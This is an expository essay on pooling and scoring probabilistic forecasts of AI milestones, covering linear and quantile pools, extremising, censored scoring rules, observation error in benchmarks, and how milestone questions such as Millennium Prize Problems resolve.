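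The two forecasters have different evidence, so their distributions have different centres. The difference between the centres widens the linear pool, bringing its average variance to 2.5. But averaging the two centres cancels part of each forecaster's error, so the pool's centre has a mean squared error of only 1.5.

The same thing happens in general. Let D be the variance of the members' centres around the pool's centre. Then

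pool's variance = members' average variance + D,

squared error of the pool's centre = members' average squared error − D.

If the members are calibrated, their squared errors match their variances on average. The pool's variance is then too large by 2D, because disagreement both widens the pool and makes its centre more accurate.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that quantile averaging gives a sharper forecast than the linear pool, with the same mean. It averages the members' widths, so the distance between their centres doesn't widen the combined forecast. In the example its variance is 2, which is above 1.5 but closer to it than the linear pool's 2.5.

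Combining forecasts without accounting for the distance between their centres can produce a badly wrong forecast. Suppose one forecaster centres a milestone on 2028 and another on 2040, each with a standard deviation of one year. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool both give a confident forecast of 2034, a date that both forecasters consider almost impossible. The linear pool keeps both peaks and has a standard deviation of 6.1 years. If the forecasters disagree about whether current methods are enough, one of them is probably about right, and there is no reason to expect the milestone midway between their dates.

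### Why the extra width may be needed

The result about excess width assumes that the members are calibrated. Suppose each panel member gives a standard deviation of 2 years, and the members' centres have a standard deviation of 1.5 years around their average. The linear pool then has a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If everyone is calibrated, the pool's centre typically misses by only 1.3 years, so the pool is much too wide. But if the members also share a bias of 2.1 years, because they have all read the same reports or all distrust the same trend, the typical miss rises to 2.5 years and the pool's width is right. The pool's centre is still wrong, but its width gives users of the forecast a fair indication of how large the error may be.

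LEAP's data suggest that its experts need the extra width. Murphy and colleagues merge their fitted curves in a linear pool and split its variance into the two parts above, which they call within-forecaster uncertainty and between-forecaster disagreement. On average, across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them. For A and B, 89% is within and 11% is between.

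This split gives some information about calibration before any question resolves. Rearranging the second equation shows that the members' average squared error equals D plus the squared error of the pool's centre, so it can't be less than D. In forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027, disagreement made up 59% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty 41%. Whatever the share turns out to be, the experts' average squared error will be at least 1.4 times the variance they stated.

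Calibrated forecasters could disagree that much on an occasional question, but not routinely. Even an average split of 49% to 51% would require the centre of the pool to be almost exactly right every time. The experts' intervals are therefore very probably too narrow overall. The general public's forecasts look worse, with only 37% of the variance within forecasters. These figures depend partly on the fitted tails and a few extreme respondents, but the conclusion agrees with the psychological evidence on interval estimates.

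The linear pool also reflects disagreement between experts, which the median expert's answers leave out. Asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave quartiles of 9%, 18% and 28%. The middle half of the pool ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is over 40% wider. The pool's standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share due to the experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%, so disagreement grew even faster than the uncertainty that individual experts acknowledged.

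### A guarantee against the average member

Even a linear pool that is too wide has a CRPS at least as good as the average of its members' scores. At any one deadline, the Brier score of the averaged probability equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their probabilities. Adding this up over all deadlines gives

CRPS of pool = average CRPS − ∫ V(x) dx,

where V(x) is the variance of the members' probabilities at deadline x. The last term can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. For A and B it is 0.29 years, so the pool scores 2.40 instead of the average of 2.69, and it would have gained the same 0.29 years if the milestone had come in 2035.

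Quantile averaging has the same kind of guarantee for the CRPS, because the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss, and the pinball loss of an averaged quantile is never more than the average of the members' losses. For the log score, the linear and logarithmic pools have the guarantee. For A and B, the logarithmic pool's gain is 0.54 whatever the outcome.

A pool can score worse than its best member. A had a better CRPS than the linear pool, and B had a better log score than both the linear and the logarithmic pool. But before the milestone arrived, nobody knew which of them to choose. The guarantee is also easy to overinterpret, because a large gain from pooling may only mean that the members were scattered and mostly bad.

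### How weather services correct an ensemble

Weather services don't have to choose a pooling rule on principle, because they can estimate the best combination from past forecasts. Two methods published in 2005 became standard. Ensemble model output statistics turns members x₁ to xₘ into a normal distribution with

mean a + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ and variance c + dS²,

where S² is the variance of the members. The coefficient a corrects a consistent bias, the b's give better members more weight, and c and d correct the width. The service chooses the coefficients that would have given the best mean CRPS over a recent training period, usually a few weeks. If an ensemble has been a degree too cold and far too narrow, the method might add a degree to the mean and use a variance of 0.5 + 2S². An ensemble with a mean of 12 degrees and a variance of 1 then becomes a forecast of 13 degrees with a variance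 of 2.5.

Bayesian model averaging keeps the form of a linear pool. It corrects each member's bias, places a bell curve around the corrected value, and weights the curves by how well each member has recently performed. Fitting the width of the curves to the whole pool's past performance can avoid the linear pool's excess width, because the curves come out narrower if the members already disagree a lot.

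Weather services have enough cases to estimate a handful of coefficients, but an AI panel has far more members and far fewer outcomes. The formula above needs 8 coefficients for a five-member ensemble and 342 for LEAP's 339 experts. Giving every expert the same weight reduces this to four, but even those would be hard to estimate. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, the errors on benchmarks and computing power ran in opposite directions, so a single bias correction would partly average them out and help with neither. Separate corrections for his four subjects would leave about 17 outcomes for estimating each one.

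A weather model's faults also change little from week to week, whereas forecasters who underestimated AI progress in 2022 may have overcorrected since. Milestone-date questions resolve in the order the milestones arrive, so the first to resolve tend to be those whose milestones came earlier than forecast. A correction fitted to them would shift forecasts earlier, even if the full set had no bias.

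### Whom to include, and with how much weight

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is useful only when their skill differs a lot. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors and typical misses of 1 year and 1.3 years. A plain average of their dates has an error variance of 0.67, and the best weights would reduce this only to 0.63. After 20 questions, the worse forecaster would have the better record about one time in eight, so estimated weights could easily make the combined forecast worse than the plain average. If the typical misses are 1 and 2 years, the plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. The best weights, 80% and 20%, reduce it to 0.80.

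Forecasting bots differ widely in skill. On Metaculus, they have answered hundreds of questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A team that matched the professionals would score zero. The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. On a yes-or-no question, that gap means the smaller team gave the right answer about 13% more probability, for example 68% instead of 60%.

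The spring round, with 173 bots, showed the same pattern in more detail. The top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until scores levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus had ranked the bots on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so the small teams' advantage didn't come simply from choosing the bots that had done best on the questions used to score the teams.

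The large teams used the median on yes-or-no questions, which protects against a few terrible bots but doesn't help when most of the bots are mediocre. Many of the bots were also similar. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 of them itself, all with the same prompt but with different language models or search tools. Near-copies add little to a pool. If two forecasters each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has an error variance of 0.95. Replacing one of them with the worse but independent forecaster from the earlier example, who typically misses by 1.3 years, lowers this to 0.67. One bot maker, whose open-source entry came eleventh in the spring, included the model Grok for this reason.

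For AI milestones, the bots' results support excluding forecasters with a clearly poor record on comparable questions and weighting the rest equally. They don't support trimming a panel of experts who have no record yet, such as ESPAI's respondents, who can't be ranked because they have no individual scores.

### Extremising

Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. In the example of chips and algorithms, suppose the chip evidence leads one forecaster to move the date a year earlier, and the algorithm evidence leads the other to do the same. The average moves one year earlier, but someone with both pieces of evidence would move the date two years earlier. If both forecasters had relied on the same evidence, one year would be right.

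Extremising corrects for this by pushing the combined forecast further in the direction the evidence points. The usual formula for a yes-or-no event raises the combined odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ, with a greater than 1.

Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Combining both pieces of evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, which corresponds to an extremising exponent of a = 2. For forecasters who share nearly all their evidence, a should be close to 1. Prieto's estimate for the small Metaculus tournament of 2019 and 2020 implies a value of about 2, but the uncertainty range was 1 to nearly 7. Bot makers in the spring tournament disagreed about whether extremising helps.

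The formula also assumes a starting probability of 50%, which is seldom right for a milestone with a near deadline. Suppose two forecasters both start at 5%, and independent evidence moves each of them to 20%. Combining the evidence correctly gives 54%. The formula with a = 2 gives 6%, because it pushes every probability below 50% towards zero. An organiser therefore has to know the base rate before extremising, and for most AI milestones nobody agrees on one.

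The equivalent for whole distributions is to multiply the densities without first raising each to a power below one, as if each forecaster had independent evidence. For A and B, this gives a normal curve centred on 2029.6 with a standard deviation of 0.98 years, slightly narrower than A's own. The milestone arrived at 2026.75, which gives this curve a log score of 5.11, worse than either forecaster alone. A panel whose members read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks should leave its pooled forecast as it is until enough questions have resolved to show that the forecast is too cautious.

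## How should a milestone that has not yet happened be scored?

When a scorer first checks a panel's forecasts, some of the milestones will have happened and many won't have. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients will die at some later date. Statisticians call such outcomes censored and handle them with survival analysis, and most of its methods also work for AI milestones. Leaving out the unresolved milestones until they resolve can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

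### Scoring only what has happened

Suppose 100 milestones are each equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years. An honest forecaster knows this and gives each a flat distribution from 0 to 10 years, while a hasty forecaster gives each a flat distribution from 0 to 4 years. After four years, 40 milestones have arrived, taking two years on average. If only those 40 are scored, the honest forecaster's median of five years looks three years too slow, although every forecast was exactly right, and the hasty forecaster's median of two years looks perfect.

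Proper scores don't solve this problem. Over the 40 milestones that have arrived, the mean CRPS is 1.87 years for the honest forecaster and 0.67 for the hasty one, and the log scores are 2.30 and 1.39. After ten years, when all 100 have arrived, the honest forecaster's mean CRPS is 1.67 and the hasty forecaster's is 2.87, and the hasty forecaster's log score is infinite.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the result is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes the density g then does best by reporting

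f(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

Scoring only the milestones that arrived by a date c gives arrivals before c a weight of 1 and later arrivals a weight of 0. Forecasters then score best by removing the probability they place after c and scaling the rest up to 100%. For the honest forecaster, this gives exactly the hasty forecast. If c is the start of 2028, Forecaster A, who gives a 6.7% chance of arrival before then, would do best by reporting 100%.

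The "extremist" simulation described earlier gives the same result for whole distributions. The extremist's mean CRPS is far worse than the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but better over the highest 5% of outcomes (0.79 against 0.96). The ranking under the log score reverses in the same way. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes easier to predict, the perfect forecaster stayed ahead even on the selected cases. But the dates of AI milestones are hard to predict, so this result gives little reassurance about scoring them.

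Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 ESPAI and judged that 10 had happened by February 2023, against about 9 implied by the experts' median answers. For six of those 10, the experts' 50% date was ten years after the survey, so someone who looked only at the 10 would conclude that the experts' forecasts were too late. But the experts had also given eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by February 2023, and four of those had not happened, including folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds. The forecasts for those four were too early, and a scorer who waits for milestones to happen would miss such cases.

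### Three scores that count every milestone

The remedy is to include every milestone but score each forecast only on what the scorer can know at date c. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle. At date c, any later outcome is known only as "later than c", so the scorer should combine all the forecast's probability after c into that one category and then apply an ordinary proper score. Let y be the milestone date and F the forecast CDF.

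The simplest version is the Brier score for "reached by c":

(F(c) − 1{y ≤ c})².

Levermore used this score and got 0.21 for the experts' median answers. He rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the experts had stated. For example, they had given a 10% chance that AI would write good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he used 10% at 5.5 years, where a straight line between the two points gives 24%. He says it would be better to fit a curve and read the probability from it.

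The second version stops the CRPS integral at c:

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, taken over deadlines x up to c.

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS from earlier, with a weight of 1 up to c and 0 afterwards. The scorer needs only the earlier of y and c to calculate it, because a milestone that arrives after c counts as "not yet" at every deadline in the integral. Unlike the full CRPS, it stays finite when a forecaster gives some probability to "never".

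The threshold-weighted CRPS is easy to compute for ensembles and small panels. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, show that it equals the ordinary CRPS after transforming the forecast and the outcome. Here, the transformation replaces every date after c with c. Suppose the five people who named 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2035 are scored at the start of 2028, and the milestone has not happened. Their dates become 2027 and four copies of 2028, and the outcome becomes 2028. The average distance from the outcome is 0.20 years, the deduction for spread is 0.16, and the score is 0.04.

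Quantile forecasts are scored the same way. If a panelist's quartiles are 2030, 2034 and 2038 and the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, the scorer changes the last two quartiles and the outcome to 2032. Only the first quartile then has a nonzero pinball loss, which is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 years.

The third version is the censored log score. It is Diks and colleagues' counterpart of the log score from earlier, with the period of interest ending at c:

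−ln f(y) if the milestone arrived by c, and −ln(1 − F(c)) if it didn't.

All three are proper if the organiser fixes c in advance. The first is an ordinary Brier score, and the second adds up Brier scores over a fixed set of deadlines. For the third, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a short proof. If a forecaster believes the density g, with CDF G, and reports f, the expected cost of misreporting is

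∫ g ln(g/f) dx, taken up to c, plus (1 − G(c)) ln[(1 − G(c)) / (1 − F(c))].

The inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, used earlier for the ordinary log score, shows that this sum is at least (G(c) − F(c)) + (F(c) − G(c)), which is zero.

For the 100 milestones, the organiser can now rank the forecasters correctly after four years instead of ten:

| Mean score at year 4, all 100 milestones | Honest | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
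| Brier score for "reached by year 4" | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Cut-off CRPS (years) | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| Censored log score | 1.23 | Infinite |

The organiser has to fix the cut-off c as a calendar date in advance. If the organiser instead waits until the milestone arrives and applies the cut-off CRPS up to that day, the milestone will have missed every deadline in the integral, so a forecast that gave it no chance of ever arriving will get the best possible score. The organiser can safely announce several dates at the start, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2035, and publish the scores for each.

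### A and B when nothing has happened by 2028

In the running example, the milestone arrived around the start of October 2026. The table compares that case with one in which the milestone still hasn't arrived at the start of 2028, the cut-off for both cases.

| | A, if reached in October 2026 | B, if reached in October 2026 | A, if not reached | B, if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.871 | 0.621 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
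| Cut-off CRPS (years) | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.070 |
| Censored log score | 4.70 | 3.08 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

B does better than A on all three scores if the milestone came early, and worse on all three if it didn't come. A had the better full CRPS even when the milestone came early, because of the late deadlines that the cut-off removes.

A gains only a small advantage over B if the milestone has not arrived by 2028, because both forecasters expected that outcome, A with a probability of 93% and B with 79%. A would need about ten uneventful questions like this one on the log score, or about five on the cut-off CRPS, to make up for its loss to B from a single arrival in October 2026. This is appropriate, since A's forecast implies that a milestone would arrive before 2028 in only about one in 15 such questions. Still, when scores are read in early 2028, forecasters who confidently predicted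 a late arrival should usually be slightly ahead, even if they gave too little probability to an early one.

None of the three scores depends on the shape of a forecast beyond c. If A had moved the remaining 93% from around 2029 to the 2090s, every number in A's "not reached" column would be the same. This limitation applies to any score, because two forecasts that agree up to c assign the same probabilities to everything the scorer has seen. Jonkers and colleagues give an example from medicine, where a study that follows patients for two years can't test a five-year survival probability without extrapolating. A good record on milestones due by 2028 is therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of someone's forecast for the 2040s.

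### Shortcuts that fail

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a "survival-CRPS" that closely resembles the cut-off version. The integral stops at c if the milestone hasn't arrived, but runs to the end of time if it has. The paper described this score as proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't. Placing probability after c worsens the score when the milestone has arrived and doesn't improve it when it hasn't, so the best forecast places none there.

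In the example with 100 milestones, the honest forecaster's survival-CRPS at year four would be 0.87 years. A forecaster who copied the honest forecast up to year four and then claimed that every remaining milestone would arrive at that moment would score 0.59. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution scored 3.88 and a false one scored 1.65.

Using each forecaster's own curve to fill in missing dates can rank a wrong forecast above the correct one. Under this method, if a milestone hasn't arrived by 2028, the scorer spreads its outcome over later years in the proportions the forecaster gave. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four standard scores to censored data and proves them proper under certain conditions. According to Jonkers and colleagues, those conditions include weights based on the true distribution, which nobody has in practice. They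 tested using each forecast's own distribution instead, in simulations with five competing forecasts, one of them correct. The log score ranked the correct forecast second under three of the four censoring patterns, and the Brier score ranked it last under one. Their own scores, which never take the adjustment from the forecast, ranked it first every time.

A scorer might also ignore the dates and check only whether the milestones arrived in the order forecast. This measure, called concordance, is popular in medicine. But it can give a false distribution a better score than the true one. In an example constructed by Rindt and colleagues, the false distribution scored 0.75 and the true one 0.54.

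### When assessment dates differ

Questions rarely all start on the same day. Suppose the honest forecaster gave the same flat ten-year forecast for 100 milestones four years ago and for another 100 two years ago. The scorer wants to check the forecast's 40% probability of arrival within four years. In the older set, 40 milestones have arrived and 60 haven't. In the newer set, 20 have arrived and 80 are still open.

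Including those 20 questions biases the score, even though their milestones certainly arrived within four years. With them, 60 of the 120 known cases are arrivals, so an honest forecast of 40% looks too low. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that under this rule the best-scoring forecast for every newer question is a 100% chance of arrival, because a newer question can count only if its milestone has arrived.

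Their solution is to leave out all 100 newer questions, including the 20. For a horizon of h years, the score is the average of

(Fᵢ(h) − yᵢ)²

over the questions that are at least h years old. Here Fᵢ(h) is the forecast probability of arrival within h years, and yᵢ is 1 if the milestone arrived by then and 0 if it didn't. The newer questions still count at every horizon up to two years.

The traditional method in survival analysis keeps the partial information by giving more weight to cases followed for longer. Let G(u) be the share of questions still under observation u years after the forecast. A milestone that arrives after T years, within the horizon h, contributes (1 − Fᵢ(h))² / G(T). One that has not arrived by h contributes Fᵢ(h)² / G(h). Questions whose observation ended before h without an arrival contribute nothing, and the scorer divides the sum by the total number of questions.

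In the example, G is 1 for the first two years and 0.5 for the next two. The 40 arrivals in the first two years, counting both sets, each have a weight of 1. The older set's 20 arrivals in its third and fourth years each have a weight of 2, as do the 60 milestones still outstanding. Arrivals therefore have a total weight of 80 out of 200, which is the correct 40%.

This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and it works only if the older questions are a fair sample of all the questions. Kvamme and Borgan found a problem with it when predicting when subscribers would leave a music streaming service. One of their models discarded customers whose observation had ended, which should have made it overestimate departures, especially at longer horizons. Yet at long horizons it got better weighted scores than a model that treated those customers correctly, because the usual weights did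 not account for how the length of observation depended on when each customer signed up. AI questions are likely to have a similar problem, because organisers tend to write harder questions as models improve.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, also object that if some events never happen and some observation periods never end, the weighted Brier score favours forecasts of early arrival, even when the scorer knows the weights exactly. I don't find this convincing, because their derivation leaves out cases in which the event never happens and the observation period never ends. These cases should count as outstanding at every horizon, and the bias disappears when they do. Their advice to stop the integrated score at about the 80th percentile of the observation times is still sensible, since few questions remain after that and each has a large weight.

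For most AI forecasts, the scorer can avoid weights. Jonkers and colleagues point out that if the assessment date of every question is known, each question can have its own cut-off. The cut-off CRPS and the censored log score then work as before, and forecasters who answered the same questions can still be compared.

Weights are needed only when observation ends unpredictably, such as when a benchmark's maintainers stop accepting results. Even then they may not help, because maintainers have good reason to retire a benchmark once models have nearly solved it, and the questions lost would often be the ones about to resolve early. If the same hidden cause affects both the milestone and the end of observation, no method can correct the bias from the recorded dates alone.

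### Questions that can close early only on a yes

A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only when 2030 arrives. Metaculus therefore scores the days after an early yes as zero.

Suppose a question is open for two years and can resolve only at the end of each year. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a yes after the first year and, failing that, a 20% chance after the second, so the honest forecast during the first year is 36%. If the platform averages the log score only up to the day of resolution, the first year's forecast makes up the whole score when the event comes early, but only half of it otherwise. In the expected score, a yes then has a weight of 0.20 + 0.16/2, or 0.28, and a no has a weight of 0.64/2, or 0.32. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 0.28/0.60, or 47%. If the platform instead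 enters a score of zero for the second year after an early yes, the first year's forecast is always half of the score, and the best report is 36%.

The zeros have the odd side effect of shrinking a forecaster's score when the event comes early. On Metaculus's scale, where higher is better, a forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 68 points if the question runs its full length, but only 6.8 if the event comes a tenth of the way through. Metaculus explains that each day is in effect a separate question, and that it has to decide the days' weights in advance.

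The same asymmetry distorts any collection of resolved questions. After one year, about 20 of 100 independent questions like the one above would have resolved yes, and none would have resolved no. A forecaster who gave each of them 36% would look far too cautious.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw in tests of AI forecasters. Researchers often test a language model on past questions whose answers it shouldn't have. One such dataset contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A model with information about how the researchers chose the questions can infer that the answer is yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, and at least 10% of those in another dataset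 were trivial for the same reason.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the scorer could have verified every possible answer by the evaluation date. For a yes-or-no question with a deadline, this means waiting for the deadline even if the event has already happened. A question that asks for a date needs a cut-off instead. When Metaculus reviewed its AI forecasts, it used the 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 continuous ones that had resolved. This excluded any date question still open, so the review may have over-represented milestones that came early.

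### Comparing forecasts at equal lead time

Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Weather services therefore score five-day forecasts against other five-day forecasts and report each lead time separately. Forecasting platforms usually combine them. In its review, Metaculus gave each question the score

1/(t₁ − t₀) × ∫ S(Pₜ, y) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁,

where t₀ is the time of the first forecast, t₁ is the closing time and S(Pₜ, y) is the score of the forecast standing at time t. A forecast that stands for two days out of three gets two-thirds of the weight. This rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date, but it doesn't show whether they saw an event coming five years ahead or five weeks ahead.

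Averaging scores over time can also favour latecomers. If the average starts at each person's first forecast, someone who joins a month before the deadline has an easier task than someone who has been forecasting for years. Metaculus's current scores avoid this by counting days before a person's first forecast as zero, which on its scale is no better than chance. The same rule would reward joining late under the Brier score or the CRPS, where zero is a perfect score. With those, the scorer should compare two people only over the days when both had a forecast in place.

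Scorers have to measure a milestone forecast's lead time from the forecast to a fixed deadline. If they measure it to the date the milestone arrived, they are again selecting forecasts by outcome. For example, a forecaster might say every January that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving that year, and be right about the odds. A scorer who looks only at forecasts from the January before the event will find a 10% forecast for something that happened every time, even though the event follows one time in ten across all Januaries, including those in years when the milestone did not arrive.

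ESPAI's fixed-years format suits this kind of comparison because respondents directly give the probability that a milestone will arrive within 10 years. That ten-year period ended in 2026 for the 2016 round and will end in 2033 for the 2023 round. If both rounds were scored on what had happened by 2033, the lead time would be 10 years for the 2023 respondents and 17 years for the 2016 respondents.

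Even at equal lead times, the two rounds can differ in difficulty. Milestones that AI systems reached between 2016 and 2023 were open questions only for the first group. The second group's score can leave them out and remain proper, because everyone knew about them before that group made its forecasts. But the remaining milestones may be harder or easier to predict, so a difference between the two groups' average scores could reflect that instead of skill. The fairest comparison is between people who forecast the same milestones at the same time.

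## What if it is unclear whether or when a milestone was reached?

The scores described so far can be computed only if the scorer knows whether and when a milestone was reached. This is often unclear for AI milestones, because evaluators revise a benchmark result after the deadline, a company stops publishing a measure, or two reasonable people read the same criterion differently. Weather forecasters have a similar problem, since measurements from rain gauges, buoys and radar all contain errors, and they have worked out how those errors affect a forecaster's scores.

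### How observation error makes good forecasts look too narrow

Suppose a forecaster predicts benchmark scores with bell curves whose standard deviation is 5 points, and this uncertainty is exactly right. If the published scores also have a measurement error of 5 points, they will scatter around the forecasts with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The forecaster's 50% intervals will then contain only 37% of the published scores, and the 90% intervals only 76%. Most people would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

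Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, produced the same effect with Lorenz's simple chaotic system, where they knew the true state. An ensemble with the right spread gave an almost flat rank histogram over 60,000 forecasts. When they added small random errors to the truth, the histogram became a steep U, very similar to that of an ensemble with a quarter of the right initial spread. Reliability diagrams changed much less.

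They then looked at ECMWF's forecasts of ocean waves three days ahead. More than 25% of the buoy measurements fell in the two outermost bins of the histogram, compared with 3.8% for a perfect ensemble. Adding random noise to each ensemble member, based on the estimated error of the buoys, reduced this to less than 10%. At least 70% of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from errors in the buoy measurements.

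The first of two standard repairs is the blurring mentioned earlier, which turns a forecast of the truth into a forecast of the measurement. For a normal curve with standard deviation σ and a measurement error with standard deviation ω, the scorer replaces the variance σ² with σ² + ω². The scorer has to estimate ω from something other than the forecasters' misses, or the repair will hide real overconfidence. When Saetra and colleagues added noise to an ensemble that was too narrow and compared it with perfect observations, part of the U shape in its rank histogram disappeared.

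The second repair leaves the forecast alone and corrects the score. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that with noisy observations, an ordinary proper score favours good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. Scores also change with the quality of the observations, which can hide a real change in forecasting skill. His corrected scores equal, on average, the scores that forecasters would have received against the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give the corrected log score for a normal forecast with mean μ:

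ln σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²) + ½ ln 2π.

The corrected score differs from the ordinary log score only in subtracting ω² from the squared miss, because measurement error adds that much on average. In the benchmark example, a rival who widened every forecast to 7.1 points would beat the honest forecaster by 0.15 on the ordinary score but lose by 0.10 on the corrected one.

The same approach works for yes-or-no milestones. If rulings are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, someone who believes a milestone is 90% likely should expect a "yes" ruling with a probability of 82%, and the ordinary Brier score rewards reporting 82%. Let S₁ and S₀ be a forecast's ordinary scores for a true "yes" and a true "no", and let e be the error rate. The corrected score after a "yes" ruling is

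((1 − e)S₁ − eS₀) / (1 − 2e),

with S₁ and S₀ swapped after a "no". A forecast of 80% gets −0.035 after a "yes" and 0.715 after a "no". If the milestone really happened, these average to 0.04, the correct Brier score. But −0.035 is better than a perfect score, so the correction makes sense only as an average over many questions, which AI forecasters seldom have.

Accounting for misclassified outcomes also requires knowing the error rate. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with tornado sightings and pilots' reports of icing, takes this rate from gold-standard data or expert opinion. The organiser of an AI tournament could estimate it by asking specialists to re-examine a sample of old rulings.

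Naveau and Bessac propose another correction, which averages the ordinary score over the possible true values, given the observation. They prove that the corrected score never has a larger variance than Ferro's. But the scorer needs to know the distribution of the truth, which for an AI milestone is what the forecasters are competing to supply. Using each forecaster's own distribution would bring back the flaw from the previous section, where a wrong forecast could outrank the correct one.

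### Benchmarks as faulty instruments

The 2025 AI Digest survey had several kinds of observation error. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first reported a year-end record of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The change doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%, and made a forecast of 75% more accurate than the median instead of less. The test also changed, because its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

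RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. The survey's final figure of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. If the model had scored 0.6 on both of the others, its average over all seven would have been 0.98, and if it had scored 1.5 on both, the average would have been 1.24. It is therefore unclear whether AI had passed the human baseline on the full benchmark. Evaluators had also not tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. Testing them could only have raised the record, so random noise with an average of zero can't represent the error from leaving them out.

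FrontierMath had a different bias. Forecasters saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's internal tests, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower results. OpenAI's o3 model scored only about 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests. Anyone who extrapolated from the starting score was therefore using OpenAI's results to predict Epoch AI's.

Revisions can change a baseline substantially. Murphy and colleagues told LEAP's panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panelists' median forecast of 18% for 2030 was therefore nine times the baseline they were given, but only about four times the revised midpoint.

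These errors matter most for short-range forecasts. Saetra and colleagues note that ECMWF's one-day forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern were about as accurate as the weather balloons used to check them. Similarly, a six-point error can decide which forecast of next year's benchmark score wins, but it hardly matters for a 2040 forecast with an interval 50 points wide.

Some disputes are about which test set-up should count, not how accurately the score was measured. Suppose a model scores 100% on a reasoning test in a set-up adapted for that model, and 70% in the standard one. Both scores are accurate, but their average of 85% doesn't describe the model's performance in either set-up. If the question is when a model will first score at least 90%, this model reaches the milestone in the adapted set-up but not in the standard one. Neither repair helps here, so the question's author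 has to name the set-up in advance or ask about each separately.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel whether AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2040.

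The criteria require credible reports by the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance counts as substantial if most members of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

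AI has since solved two of the problems. The first concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's (2026) *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents found the solution on 5 September 2026, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours. OpenAI announced it on 8 September. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof developed with Claude on 20 November, and others verified it the next day.

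On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Navier–Stokes problem "apparently" settled, but in late November it still listed both problems as "Active". Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Neither proof can therefore win a prize before September 2028. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010.

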